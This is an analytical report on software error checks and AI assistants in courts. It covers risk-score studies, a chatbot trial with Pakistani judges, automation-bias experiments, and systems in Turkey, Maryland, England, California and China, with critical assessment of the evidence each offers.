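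### Judges and risk scores

In American criminal courts, judges often see scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on how judges use these scores. Judges commonly ignore them, and the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions.

In the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891, judges' decisions matched the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, 70% of the time. Error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without the score. The 70% agreement rate does not measure how often the score changed a decision, because a judge who would have released most defendants anyway will often agree with a tool that recommends release.

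A sentencing score in Virginia influenced judges less over time, whereas people who worry about automation bias usually assume that reliance will grow. The judges may have learned the score's limits or just lost interest. Departing from its advice did not always improve their decisions. They tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, even after the researchers accounted for other factors.

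Another study in the review covered 62 judges. Some made better bail decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used additional information well. For example, they were more cautious about violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm often jailed people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. So a court can't tell from the number of overrides alone whether its judges are using a tool well.

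*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises earlier research for treating a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait. It proposes a model in which that willingness also depends on the experiment's design. If that is right, a court can't assume that a 70% agreement rate from one trial will apply to its own judges.

### Why an error flag is different

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. That may be fair for risk scores, but it doesn't follow that people won't over-rely on error checks.

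A risk score predicts one thing that matters to the judge's decision. The judge may also care about punishment or deterrence, and may know something about the defendant that isn't in the database. Releasing a defendant with a high score may therefore be reasonable, even if the defendant later reoffends. By contrast, when software flags a seven-year sentence for an offence with a five-year maximum, the judge can check the flag by looking up the maximum.

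Risk scores also differ from error checks because a judge sees a score for every defendant, while an error check raises no flag in most cases. The judge may take the absence of a flag as a sign that the decision is lawful, and so can miss an error that the check failed to catch. Studies of risk scores barely test for these omission errors.

Judges may also find it easier to hand over the checking of dates and maximum sentences than the decision whether someone is dangerous, because many probably see the checking as a chore and the decision as the core of their job. I expect this to make over-reliance more likely with error checks than with risk scores, but we can't tell from the risk-score studies or the Los Angeles trial.

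### Sitting judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with serving judges tested a general assistant rather than an error check. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes, along with a course on how to use it. Another received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The control group took only the general course.

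Judges who received the specific training sent about 212 more chatbot prompts each than the control group, while those who took the general course sent 25 more. The specific training covered false citations and how to check answers against the sources. Judges who received it made more requests to improve or summarise text than the other chatbot users, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot.

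In a district with the median share of trained judges, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, and the appeal rate did not rise. But only about 20% of judges in such a district were in the trained group. If all the extra cases came from them, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases than before. That is a large increase from a tool they prompted about five times a week, so the true effect may well be smaller.

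The appeal rate is also a weak test of whether judges caught the chatbot's mistakes, because someone has to notice an error before appealing over it. The researchers could not yet measure how often higher courts reversed the decisions. About a fifth of prompts asked the chatbot for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from the judge. The experiment doesn't show how often judges accepted wrong answers to these prompts.

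### Citations and explanations

Worledge and colleagues gave the Default Assistant citations partly to reduce over-reliance. They summarise earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while checkable evidence sometimes reduced the problem. A language model's explanation may also not match how it reached its answer. The analysts who repeated their AI's arguments show how persuasive a good explanation can be when either option is defensible.

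An earlier experiment with 206 law students, also cited in the paper, compared two aids for reading legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve quality.

The Los Angeles trial can't show that citations reduced over-reliance, because every student with the assistant saw them. Testing this would require a third group that saw recommendations without citations. The citations probably saved time when the slow part was finding a fact. Students checked payment dates 34% faster with the assistant. They checked ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning, only 18% faster, and that difference could be due to chance.

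A citation is also less useful when the software has missed something. If the assistant cites a declaration that supports one payment date but doesn't retrieve another that gives a different date, the reviewer has no link to the second declaration. And people may not look at the evidence even when it is in front of them, as the students in the flight simulator showed.

### Training, accountability and second readers

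Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight simulator to test whether training or a second person would reduce errors. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. A second clerk who sees the same screen may therefore add little protection, as in the English youth custody case where the person double-checking a date repeated the first person's mistake.

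In an experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, and were right more often, when they gained money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones. They still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

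These results give reason to doubt that warning users about automation bias is enough to prevent it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help users stay aware of this bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on awareness neglects causes in the software's design and the workplace. For example, a clerk with four minutes per case may not have time to open the file, even if they know about automation bias.

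### Deciding before the flag appears

A court could also require judges to record their own decision before the software shows its result, so that they have to check the sentence without knowing whether it will be flagged. This should reduce omission errors, at least if judges do the check and don't just click through to see the result.

Nobody in the Los Angeles trial worked this way, and the related evidence is mixed. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the AI's lean made analysts who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch. A judge who has already recorded a decision might therefore reject a correct flag or give in to a wrong one.

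Recording a decision before seeing the software's results also takes time. In Los Angeles, it would remove most of the time the assistant saves, since the attorney would have to search the file before seeing any quotations. A court could limit the extra time by hiding the results at first in only a random sample of cases. It could also use the sample to measure how many errors people catch without help.

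### Planted errors

Unflagged errors are too rare for a court to find out how many of them judges catch just by waiting for them to occur. If 0.65% of sentences are unlawful, the rough minimum for the Crown Court, and the software flags 90% of those, only about one sentence in 1,500 would contain an unflagged error. Many judges would go years without meeting one.

A court could instead plant errors in copies of old cases, turn off the flags for them, and mix the copies with ordinary work. The flight simulator experiment used this method to measure automation bias, leaving out the announcements for six of 100 events. It did not test whether planted errors make people more careful in the long run. Planted errors might do so, because people tend to adjust their behaviour more after seeing a system fail than after seeing it work.

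The results would be imprecise unless the court planted many errors. If a group of judges caught 15 out of 30, their true detection rate could be from about a third to two-thirds. The planted errors would also have to resemble those the software misses, such as a wrong conviction date in the file. If every planted error were a sentence above the maximum, judges might learn to check the maximum but not the date.

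## Checks in use: what courts in several countries report

Courts that use error checks mostly publish descriptions, forecasts and simple before-and-after counts, and rarely run experiments on the checks. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it comes from real cases and sometimes covers several years. The table compares six systems.

| System | What it does | When | Who sees the result | Compulsory? | Published results |
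|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UYAP, Turkey | Warns of basic judicial errors | During the case | The user | Built into the courts' software | Time saved on office tasks |
| Case management, Texas | Flags due and overdue events | During the case | Court staff | Built into the courts' software | None known |
| Guidelines system, Maryland | Calculates the recommended sentence range | Ideally before sentencing | Judge and sentencing commission | Yes, in the pilot court | Errors before the pilot, delays, missing worksheets |
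| SentencingACE, England and Wales | Shows the legal limits for an offence | After the judge chooses a sentence | Whoever opens it | No | None known |
| Copilot, England and Wales | Looks for inconsistencies in a judgment | After the judge writes it | The judge | No | One judge's experience |
| Learned Hand, California | Researches the law and writes drafts | Before the judge decides | Judges and court attorneys | No | None yet |

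### Warnings during ordinary work

Turkey's courts use a national computer system called UYAP, which the Justice Ministry started in 2000 and finished installing by the end of 2007. A ministry paper from about 2009, *Turkish e-justice project "UYAP"*, describes a feature that can warn users about "basic judicial errors" at any stage of a case, especially during hearings. Warnings and suggestions appear as on-screen labels when the user asks for help or when the software finds something important in the case data.

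Turkish courts have had to exchange documents electronically since July 2008, so judges and clerks have UYAP open anyway and judges can't easily avoid it. The paper doesn't list the errors that trigger a warning, which could range from a missing document to a detainee held for too long. It is also unclear whether anyone besides the user finds out about an ignored warning. The system logs every action and lets inspectors examine a court's work remotely, so the ministry could probably have collected this information.

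The ministry expected that, with the warnings, the Supreme Court would send back 80% fewer cases for procedural errors, but it doesn't appear to have published a later count that would confirm this forecast. The only success reported in the same passage is that the system helped to catch many fugitives, which has little to do with procedural errors by judges.

An 80% fall in returned cases would have been remarkable. If judges act on 90% of correct warnings, the software would have to flag 89% of the errors that used to lead to a return, and the judges would have to stay just as careful about the rest. Many procedural errors, such as inadequate reasons for a decision, also leave no trace in a database. If the software could detect the error in only 60% of the returned cases, even perfect warnings could not reduce returns by more than 60%.

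The paper gives before-and-after figures for office tasks. Getting a criminal record took a minute instead of one to 15 days, and transferring a file took two or three minutes instead of 15 to 20 days. These savings are believable because nobody had to transport the documents any more. Quick access to criminal records may also prevent some unlawful sentences, such as those that overlook a compulsory minimum for repeat offenders. But the figures don't show how often warnings were correct or whether anyone acted on them.

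The ministry first described a newer part of UYAP as an error check and later as a prediction tool. In April 2025 Servet Gül, the ministry's head of information technology, described an AI model that corrects data entry errors in prosecutors' files. It matches new entries with terrorist organisations already registered in the system, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Gül said its purpose was to improve statistics, international reports and data management. By June 2026 the ministry was describing a system that predicts a possible link to an organisation and helps judges and prosecutors make decisions, according to *Turkish government using AI tool to predict alleged 'terrorist group' links*, an article from the advocacy group Stockholm Center for Freedom.

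The second use needs much higher accuracy than the first. A wrong organisation in a statistical field slightly distorts the ministry's totals, but a judge who sees the same wrong prediction before the verdict might give it weight against the defendant. The judge also can't check the prediction by looking up a number.

Alerts in American state courts are usually simpler. The Texas list of mandatory software features described earlier, which dates from 2009 or before, compares five commercial products. OCA marked four as having the alert for due and overdue events. The software must also list the events due between two dates and detect when a scheduled event falls on a weekend or holiday. The weekend warning would help a clerk book a hearing, but it wouldn't settle whether a legal deadline that falls on a Saturday moves to Friday or Monday, which was the difficulty with custody time limits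 in England.

The ticks show only that the products have these functions, not how many alerts a clerk gets, which could be three a day or 300. The list also requires a log of who entered, changed or deleted each piece of information, and a court could use this log to see what happens after an alert. The alerts are probably working if clerks usually record a hearing result within a day. If clerks mostly move the due date by hand, they may just be learning to clear the list.

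### A tool that judges have to open

Mr Justice Jeremy Johnson of the High Court designed SentencingACE, the reference tool for Crown Court judges, and gave it to the Sentencing Council. The Council had a small working group refine it and several judges test it, then launched it on 16 December 2021. In *Council launches SentencingACE tool for Crown Court judges* (2021), the Council stresses that it is "not a decision-making tool" and does not have the status of a sentencing guideline.

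Judges previously had to check reference books to confirm that a sentence was lawful. With SentencingACE, they look up the offence and compare their intended sentence with the legal requirements for the offence, the offender, and the type and level of penalty. In principle, this comparison can catch a sentence of the wrong type, as in Price's case, as well as one of the wrong length.

The judge makes the comparison, so the software raises no flags. This avoids alert fatigue, and a judge can't mistake the absence of a flag for approval. But the tool can't help a judge who doesn't open it. Singh's judge imposed the 30-month term for dangerous driving in May 2022, five months after the launch, and Walker's judge imposed the seven-year sentence in May 2024. Both offences are common in the Crown Court, so the tool almost certainly covered them. The judges may have opened it and still got the maximum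 wrong, but it seems much more likely that they didn't open it.

The lawyers at Walker's sentencing could also have consulted the tool, which the Sentencing Council intended for prosecution and defence lawyers as well as judges. Lawyers have a duty to tell the court about relevant sentencing issues. But the prosecutor was in the middle of another trial and probably had even less time to consult the tool than the judge.

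At the launch, Lord Justice Holroyde, then chairman of the Sentencing Council, said that the tool "should reduce the number of appeals that stem from technical sentencing errors" (Sentencing Council, 2021). The Council doesn't seem to have published a count of such appeals since, or figures on how many judges use the tool. Any fall in these appeals could also be due to the Sentencing Code, which took effect about a year before the launch.

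On 28 May 2026 the Council published the simplified version without giving a reason. One possible reason is the work needed to keep the original up to date. The Council had planned to extend the original to most offences the Crown Court deals with, and it never guaranteed complete accuracy. The Sentencing Act 2026 had also begun to change the rules two months earlier. This is a guess, and the Council may instead have found that judges wanted something shorter.

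The tool's stated purpose has also changed slightly. In 2021 it was for confirming that a chosen sentence was lawful, whereas the Sentencing Council says the new one helps judges "note the relevant statutory provisions and sentencing guidelines". More judges may now see it early, as a reminder, because it opens beside the guideline they read while still choosing a sentence. The risk is that fewer will return to it for a final check after they have added up the terms and chosen the type of sentence.

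Two weeks earlier, the Council had added two calculators to its website that work out the reduction in a prison term for a guilty plea (Sentencing Council, 2026). Both judges and magistrates can use them. Magistrates' access could matter more than any feature of SentencingACE, because magistrates' courts pass most sentences and SentencingACE is only for the Crown Court. The calculators prevent errors by doing the arithmetic for the user, as Maryland's system does.

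### Letting software do the sums

Maryland's sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence range for each case, which judges must consider. A prosecutor or a parole and probation agent usually starts a worksheet by scoring the offence and the offender, looking up the range in a table, and adding ranges together if there are several offences. The judge must then review the worksheet for completeness and accuracy. This was all done on paper until the state's sentencing commission built a web application, the Maryland Automated Guidelines System (MAGS).

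One large court tested MAGS for six months from May 2012. *Improving Judicial Administration Through Implementation of an Automated Sentencing Guidelines System* (Fox, Yamagata and colleagues, 2016) compared this period with the same months of 2011. Two of the four evaluators worked for the commission that built the software and two for Montgomery County Circuit Court, so the evaluation was not independent.

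In the 2011 period, the court submitted 186 paper worksheets, and 27 of them (14.5%) had at least one calculation error. Some had more than one, so there were 30 errors in total.

| Error on the paper worksheet | Number |
|---|---:|
| Wrong cell of the guidelines table | 11 |
| Range never calculated | 5 |
| Wrong seriousness category | 4 |
| Ranges added wrongly | 4 |
| Statutory minimum or maximum ignored | 3 |
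| Offender or offence score added wrongly | 2 |
| Drug offence scored as an offence against a person | 1 |

Most of these errors resulted in bad advice to the judge but did not involve a legal limit. Only three worksheets, or 1.6%, ignored a statutory minimum or maximum, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 4.6%. Even in those three cases, the sentence the judge passed may still have been lawful. For example, a worksheet might recommend four to seven years for an offence with a five-year maximum, and the judge might choose four and a half.

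Fox and colleagues conclude that MAGS prevented all of these types of error because it calculates the range automatically. They inferred this from the software's design rather than measuring it. They did not publish a count of errors in the pilot worksheets, and their list of measures notes only that the software "has built-in functionality that eliminates such errors".

The inference is reasonable for mistakes in addition, which software doesn't make. It is weaker for the seriousness category and the type of offence, which depend on someone entering the right offence. If a prosecutor leaves out an earlier conviction, MAGS will add the scores it has correctly, but the total will be wrong. The judge then sees a total with no sign that anything is missing, and may be less inclined to check it than a handwritten one.

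The change may also have removed a second check by a person. Commission staff used to verify the paper worksheets before typing them into a database, which is probably how they found the 27 errors. MAGS sends the data directly, and Fox and colleagues list less time spent reviewing calculations as a benefit. That makes sense if the only errors were in the arithmetic, but someone reviewing the calculations might also notice that the offence looks wrong.

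The gain in speed is much clearer. The details of a sentence took an average of 203 days to reach the commission's database on paper, and 11 days with MAGS. The paper worksheets spent 185 of those 203 days waiting at the commission, so the time before they got there fell only from about 18 days to 11. Faster data lets the commission notice problems with its guidelines sooner, but it doesn't help a defendant whose range was wrong at the hearing.

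Staff also often could not submit a MAGS worksheet at the hearing or straight afterwards, either because nobody had entered the necessary information beforehand or because the judge had too many cases that day. When the information had not been entered, the judge probably had no calculated range to look at when deciding the sentence.

### Chasing missing worksheets

Maryland law did not require the court to ensure that every eligible case had a worksheet, and the court did not track worksheets before the pilot. For MAGS, the court changed its case management system to mark the hearings that needed a worksheet, so that the judge's assistant could ask the prosecutor or agent for it in advance.

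The court also began emailing a monthly report listing each eligible case, the status of its worksheet and the suggested next step. The court expects the judge or an assistant to deal with every outstanding worksheet within two weeks. Judges have occasionally scheduled a hearing just to find out why nobody had prepared a worksheet despite repeated requests.

These reports do the same job as an overdue alert but are harder to dismiss, because someone has to act on each case and the next report will show whether they did. They do not track whether a sentence fell within the recommended range, so judges have no reason to fear that the reports will expose an unusual but lawful sentence. That is a worry with the Chinese systems that send deviation alerts to a judge's superiors.

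| Year | Eligible cases | Share with a worksheet | Missing worksheets (approx.) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 | 987 | 77% | 227 |
| 2013 | 1,100 | 95% | 55 |
| 2014 | 1,073 | 90% | 107 |

The number of missing worksheets fell by about three quarters in a year, then nearly doubled in 2014, an increase too large to be chance. People may have paid less attention to the reports once the reports were no longer new, but Fox and colleagues don't explain the change, and it could have other causes, such as new staff.

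The full improvement was probably larger than the table shows, because the pilot began in May 2012 and had already affected the figures in the first row. The court submitted 186 worksheets in six months of 2011 and 372 in the same months of 2012. If it had about 490 eligible cases in each period, half the total for 2012, the share with worksheets that reached the commission rose from about 38% to 75%. This estimate is rough because the number of cases may have been different in 2011, and Maryland courts sometimes held paper worksheets until they had a large bundle to post.

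The worksheets also became more complete. People had answered the questions about the victim so rarely that the commission discussed whether to keep them. Among cases that could have involved a victim, the share with at least one of these questions answered rose from 66% to 85%. Where the worksheet clearly indicated a victim, the share with every question answered rose from 8% to 66%.

Fox and colleagues counted these answers in the same way before and during the pilot, so this result is better supported than their conclusion about calculation errors. They suggest that the screen layout and the extra attention during the pilot may both have helped. MAGS also makes some fields compulsory, but a hurried assistant may pick any answer, right or wrong, to get to the next screen.

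### AI assistants that read or write drafts

Language models have made it possible to check a judgment without first building a rule table. Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Chancery Division of the High Court in England and Wales, described how he does this in an April 2026 speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). After finishing a judgment, he asks a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot to identify any internal inconsistencies in it. Every judge in England and Wales has access to this version and can choose whether to use it.

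Birss called the method "remarkably effective". He doesn't always agree with Copilot's suggestions, but he has clarified the wording of some drafts because of them. This is one senior judge's impression, with no count of how many suggestions were right. Birss is well placed to tell useful suggestions from useless ones, but not to notice inconsistencies that both he and Copilot missed.

A check for inconsistencies is narrower than a check for legal errors. It could catch a judgment that dates a contract to 3 May in one paragraph and 5 May in another, but it might not catch the error in Walker's sentence, because four years in custody and three under supervision add up to the stated seven. To catch that error, the judge would have to ask whether the sentence was lawful, and the model would have to identify which version of the law applied.

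Birss sees Copilot's suggestions only after he has written the judgment, so they can't influence his first version. SentencingACE's original instructions also called for the check at that point. This order protects the judge's own reasoning, but a judge who knows that Copilot will check the draft next may proofread it less carefully.

In the same speech, Birss pointed out that these models do not always answer the same question the same way. A rule table that flags a seven-year sentence once will flag it every time, but Copilot may find something on a second attempt that it missed on the first. If each attempt had a 70% chance of finding a particular inconsistency, two independent attempts would find it 91% of the time. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a model tends to miss the same things twice. Each attempt can also add false alarms.

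English judges also use AI to prepare anonymised judgments, particularly in family cases. The software suggests what to remove, and the judge decides. Some judges said it had found details that were not obvious, such as combinations of facts that could identify someone. Where the law protects a person's identity, leaving in such a combination is an error, and a search for names would not find it.

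The British government plans to test AI assistants in the Crown Court, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The assistants will analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial, but none of these tasks involves checking a draft sentence.

The same is true of a pilot in California. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from Learned Hand, a company that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters article published by LAist. The contract is worth about $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven attorneys access,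 mostly to draft research memos for judges.

Here the software writes the first draft and people check it for mistakes. One Los Angeles judge, discussing petitions from prisoners who say racial bias affected their conviction or sentence, feared that courts would use the draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The contract would allow the software to be used for these petitions, but the court says this hasn't started. The fear is reasonable, given how often the professional analysts who worked with Claude Code took the option it favoured.

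A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. With old motions, a bad draft can't harm anyone, and evaluators can compare each draft with the judge's ruling. But that ruling may be wrong. If the judge overlooked an expired deadline and the software flagged it, a simple comparison would count this as a software error. Someone therefore has to review the disagreements, as the researchers who tested citation-checking software did.

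The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilot. The year-long study of the Default Assistant, planned for the same court, is more likely to show whether software reduces errors, because a lawyer can verify whether a file meets each of the seven requirements, while it is much harder to agree on whether the analysis in a draft ruling is sound.

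### What before-and-after figures can show

A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when the change is large and has an obvious cause. MAGS almost certainly caused most of the fall from 203 days to 11, because it removed a backlog of paper that had waited about six months for someone to type it in.

It is less clear what reduced the number of missing worksheets, because the court introduced the marked hearings, the monthly reports and MAGS as part of the same project. The reports alone might have produced most of the improvement, and the court could have sent them without new sentencing software. Fox and colleagues had no comparison court that made only some of these changes. The effect of software is also harder to measure when a court buys it after an unusually bad year, because errors would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

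The number of appeals is an especially poor measure of errors. Suppose courts pass 600 unlawful sentences a year and lawyers notice 40% of them, which leads to 240 appeals. A new reference tool then reduces the errors to 450, but lawyers also use it to check sentences already passed, and now notice 60% of the unlawful ones. Appeals rise to 270 even though errors have fallen by a quarter. This could happen with SentencingACE, because lawyers can use it too.

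A fall in appeals can be just as misleading. The number of sentence appeals the Court of Appeal decides each year is now less than half the Law Commission's earlier estimate. This doesn't show that SentencingACE reduced appeals, because the two figures may not count the same things, and the Sentencing Code and the pandemic both came between them. To test the Turkish forecast, the ministry would need to know what share of all the cases the Supreme Court reviewed went back for procedural errors, since the raw number also depends on how many people appeal.

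Detecting a change in rare errors takes more cases than one court can supply. At the 2011 error rate, about 54 of the 372 worksheets from the Maryland pilot would have contained errors, so an audit could easily have detected a large fall. But the earlier, smaller group of worksheets contained only three ignored statutory limits. Even if an audit had found none in the pilot worksheets, there would be about a one in 27 chance of all three falling in the earlier group if the software had made no difference.

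A simple count of errors can also hide over-reliance. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 sentences were unlawful, and a judge working alone missed ten of them. Suppose software flags 180 of the 200, and the judge corrects all of those but catches only 60% of the other 20. Eight errors now get through instead of ten. But if the software stopped working without anyone noticing, and the judge still caught only 60% of unflagged errors, 80 would get through, eight times as many as before the court had the software.

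Maryland introduced MAGS gradually and expected to cover the whole state by April 2020, so the commission could have run a better test by comparing courts that already had the software with courts still waiting for it. Auditors would have needed to take a random sample of cases from both groups and recalculate each range from the case file, instead of only checking the arithmetic on the worksheet. They would also have found the worksheets where MAGS had correctly added up the wrong scores.

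## Chinese courts: alerts that reach a judge's superiors

For many years Chinese judges needed a superior's approval before issuing a judgment. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), the country's highest court, dropped this requirement in its reforms of 2014 to 2017 because it exposed judges to improper interference. But the SPC feared that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently. This had already happened in some of the first courts to end prior approval, according to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, a 2019 article by the legal researcher Meng Yu and the lawyer Guodong Du. The SPC responded in part with software that compares judgments with past ones.

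### From a draft to a superior's screen

Before ruling, the judge has to search for similar cases, often using software that suggests them. A program then compares the draft ruling with those cases, or with a statistical model fitted to past cases, and raises a deviation alert if the gap is large. In the version Meng and Du describe, the alert goes automatically to the judge's superiors, who can then start a supervision procedure.

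Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes two further features. Some platforms propose a "correction" to the draft, and judges must justify a deviation to the court's leaders before they can proceed. Courts have bought or built their own systems, so a given court may have only some of these features.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Sentencing in Chinese Criminal Justice* (Shi, 2022) shows how Little Judge Bao, a commercial prediction tool, works out an expected sentence from official guidelines and past cases. The user selects the offence and ticks the relevant circumstances. In Shi's example, the program starts from 66 to 69 months and adds one month for the large sum involved. The guidelines allow a reduction of up to 60% for the mitigating circumstances, such as a confession and compensation. The program recommends the full 60%, which leaves 27 to 28 months.

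Suppose a court used that figure for deviation alerts, and a judge who found the compensation inadequate allowed only a 30% reduction. The sentence would be about 48 months. That is well within the guidelines, but it would probably raise an alert because it is 20 months above the expected figure.

In *被敞视的法官* ("The judge in the panopticon", 2024), Fan Chuanming, a law professor in Shanghai, writes that superiors log in through their own entrance and see each judge's cases, the stage each case has reached, what the judge did at that stage and how far it departs from a preset standard. If the judge follows the standard, the system sends no alert. The title refers to a prison design in which guards can see every inmate, but inmates can't tell when someone is watching. Judges likewise know that a superior could look at any time, but not whether one is looking.

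### Deadlines and frozen cases

The courts of Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, combine deadline warnings with supervision. Their platform sets a time limit for each stage of a case and can warn the judge when a deadline is near (Papagianneas, 2021, *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*). Each court chooses which kinds of cases the platform flags to a higher court. Someone there decides whether a flagged case needs supervision and, if so, uses the platform to guide the lower court.

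If the platform detects a step that breaks the rules, it can freeze the case until the judge meets the supervision requirements and the court president approves. A judge can't dismiss a freeze as they could a flag. But if the president takes a week to approve and the time limit keeps running, a freeze could cause the delay that the deadline warnings are meant to prevent.

According to Fan, the SPC's policy is for courts to build time limits into their software for every step from filing to archiving. Shanghai's courts use a system with 23 warning points. The intermediate court in Taizhou, in Zhejiang province, has 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts, which are meant to prevent corruption. Fan doesn't list the indicators, so it is unclear how many concern legal deadlines and how many concern habits that merely look suspicious.

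### What courts report and what researchers found

The SPC's best-known figures come from its own information centre. In July 2022 the centre's director, Xu Jianfeng, and colleagues reported in an official engineering journal that AI had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. They also said it had saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours and society more than 300 billion yuan from 2019 to 2021, according to Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*.

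At the 2025 caseload of about 37.5 million, 1.7 billion hours saved over three years would be about 15 hours per case. That is possible if the total includes time people no longer spent travelling to court, but it does not show that alerts catch errors. Software that drafts documents can cut a judge's workload by a third even if every deviation alert is wrong.

Fan notes that the SPC also wanted the software that helps judges with cases to be at least 90% accurate by 2025. This is a weak target for an error check, because a program that never raises an alert would meet it if errors are rare.

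Local courts also mostly report speed. In Suzhou, 655 judges used a "judicial assistant" for 132,000 cases, and in most of them it roughly halved the time for reviewing files and drafting documents, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025). Shenzhen's court told William Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, that its judges handled 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 with an AI system. That rise was far larger than the 8.9% increase in cases concluded nationwide that year, although new staff or simpler cases could explain part of it. These figures don't show whether the judgments contained fewer mistakes.

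The account of Yibin comes from a case study in an annual report by a research centre at the state-affiliated Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Officials and researchers connected with the courts wrote the report's case studies, so they had reason to present the systems favourably. Yet according to the Yibin study, many judges resisted supervision because they wanted to try cases independently, and senior officials feared people would mistake supervision for illegitimate interference. Papagianneas gives no figures from the study on how many alerts were correct or what judges did with them.

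Luo relied on fieldwork and documents. The University of Cologne's European Chinese Law Research Hub published a summary of the work in March 2026. A provincial high court told Luo that supervision was moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu province said that a platform for drafting whole judgments offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views. The summary doesn't give the number of courts Luo studied or judges Luo interviewed. It is good evidence that some judges feel this pressure, but it can't show how common the pressure is or how many sentences it changes.

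By 2019, Meng and Du had also talked to judges who used such systems. The judges complained that the "similar" cases were often not similar enough to be useful. Experienced judges saw no need for the tools, while newer ones were willing to learn from them. Poor matches are a bigger problem when an alert goes to a superior, because the judge then has to explain why the comparison is wrong.

### Unequal sentences, corruption and carelessness

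Supporters of the software point out that judges can treat similar defendants differently. The ordinary sentencing range for rape, for example, is three to ten years. According to Shi, before China had detailed sentencing guidelines, judges chose a term within such ranges based on preference and experience, often without giving reasons, which left room for arbitrary decisions and corruption.

Courts in Shandong province began using computer sentencing in 2006 in response to the same problems. Ji (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, lists abuse of discretion, corruption and miscarriages of justice among the reasons courts and the public found it attractive. The president of Zichuan District Court, where it started, said that judges in rural, mountainous areas often lacked professional training and abused their discretion, and the software was meant to hold them to a common standard.

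Papagianneas and Junius found similar reasoning in official policy documents (*Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, 2023). In these documents, fairness largely means applying the same rules and procedures to everyone and keeping judges accountable within the court system. On that view, an alert that makes a judge explain an unusual sentence protects the defendant.

The differences between judges may be smaller than this argument suggests. In Wu Yuhao's (吴) study of Beijing judgments, described earlier, the judge's identity explained only a small part of the variation in sentences. Wu proposes leaving most judges' discretion alone and correcting the few whose sentences differ clearly from their colleagues', especially those who differ on several offences. A court could do this with a yearly review instead of an alert on every draft.

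Deviation alerts probably catch only crude cases of corruption. In the earlier burglary example, sentences averaged 24 months and the program flagged anything under 12. A judge who took a bribe to cut a sentence from 24 months to 14 would raise no alert. Careless mistakes are easier to detect if they produce an extreme number, such as 60 months typed instead of 6.

The platforms may do more against corruption by recording what superiors do. Yibin's system logs every step, including guidance that used to be informal and unrecorded. A court president who wants to change a junior judge's decision would therefore leave a trace when using the platform, but not when telephoning the judge.

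### Conforming without being convinced

A judge might shorten a sentence because of automation bias, when an alert has convinced them that it is too long. They might also shorten it under pressure to conform, while still believing that the alert is wrong, because keeping the original sentence would mean writing a justification and attracting a superior's attention. These problems need different solutions, even though the defendant gets the same sentence.

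Showing the judge the cases behind an alert might reduce automation bias, since the judge could see that they differ from the one at hand. It would help much less if the judge already knows this and follows the alert to avoid trouble with superiors. Most of the experiments on automation bias described earlier tested whether people believed a machine, so they can't measure this pressure.

Fan attributes the pressure to how Chinese courts assess judges. Courts prefer measures they can count, and use the results to decide bonuses, promotions and who remains a judge. A purely self-interested judge will therefore exercise little discretion, meet the formal standards and close more cases. Fan's argument holds as long as judges think ignoring an alert might count against them, even if no one is punished for it.

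Shi warns that a judge who gives a lighter sentence than the software suggests may have to explain it in detail and risks discipline or even an accusation of corruption, while a judge who follows a bad suggestion can blame the software. Shi proposes that judges should have to give reasons when they follow the software too. Judges would then have less incentive to conform, because agreeing would no longer save them any writing. Shi also thinks the software should never suggest an exact number of months.

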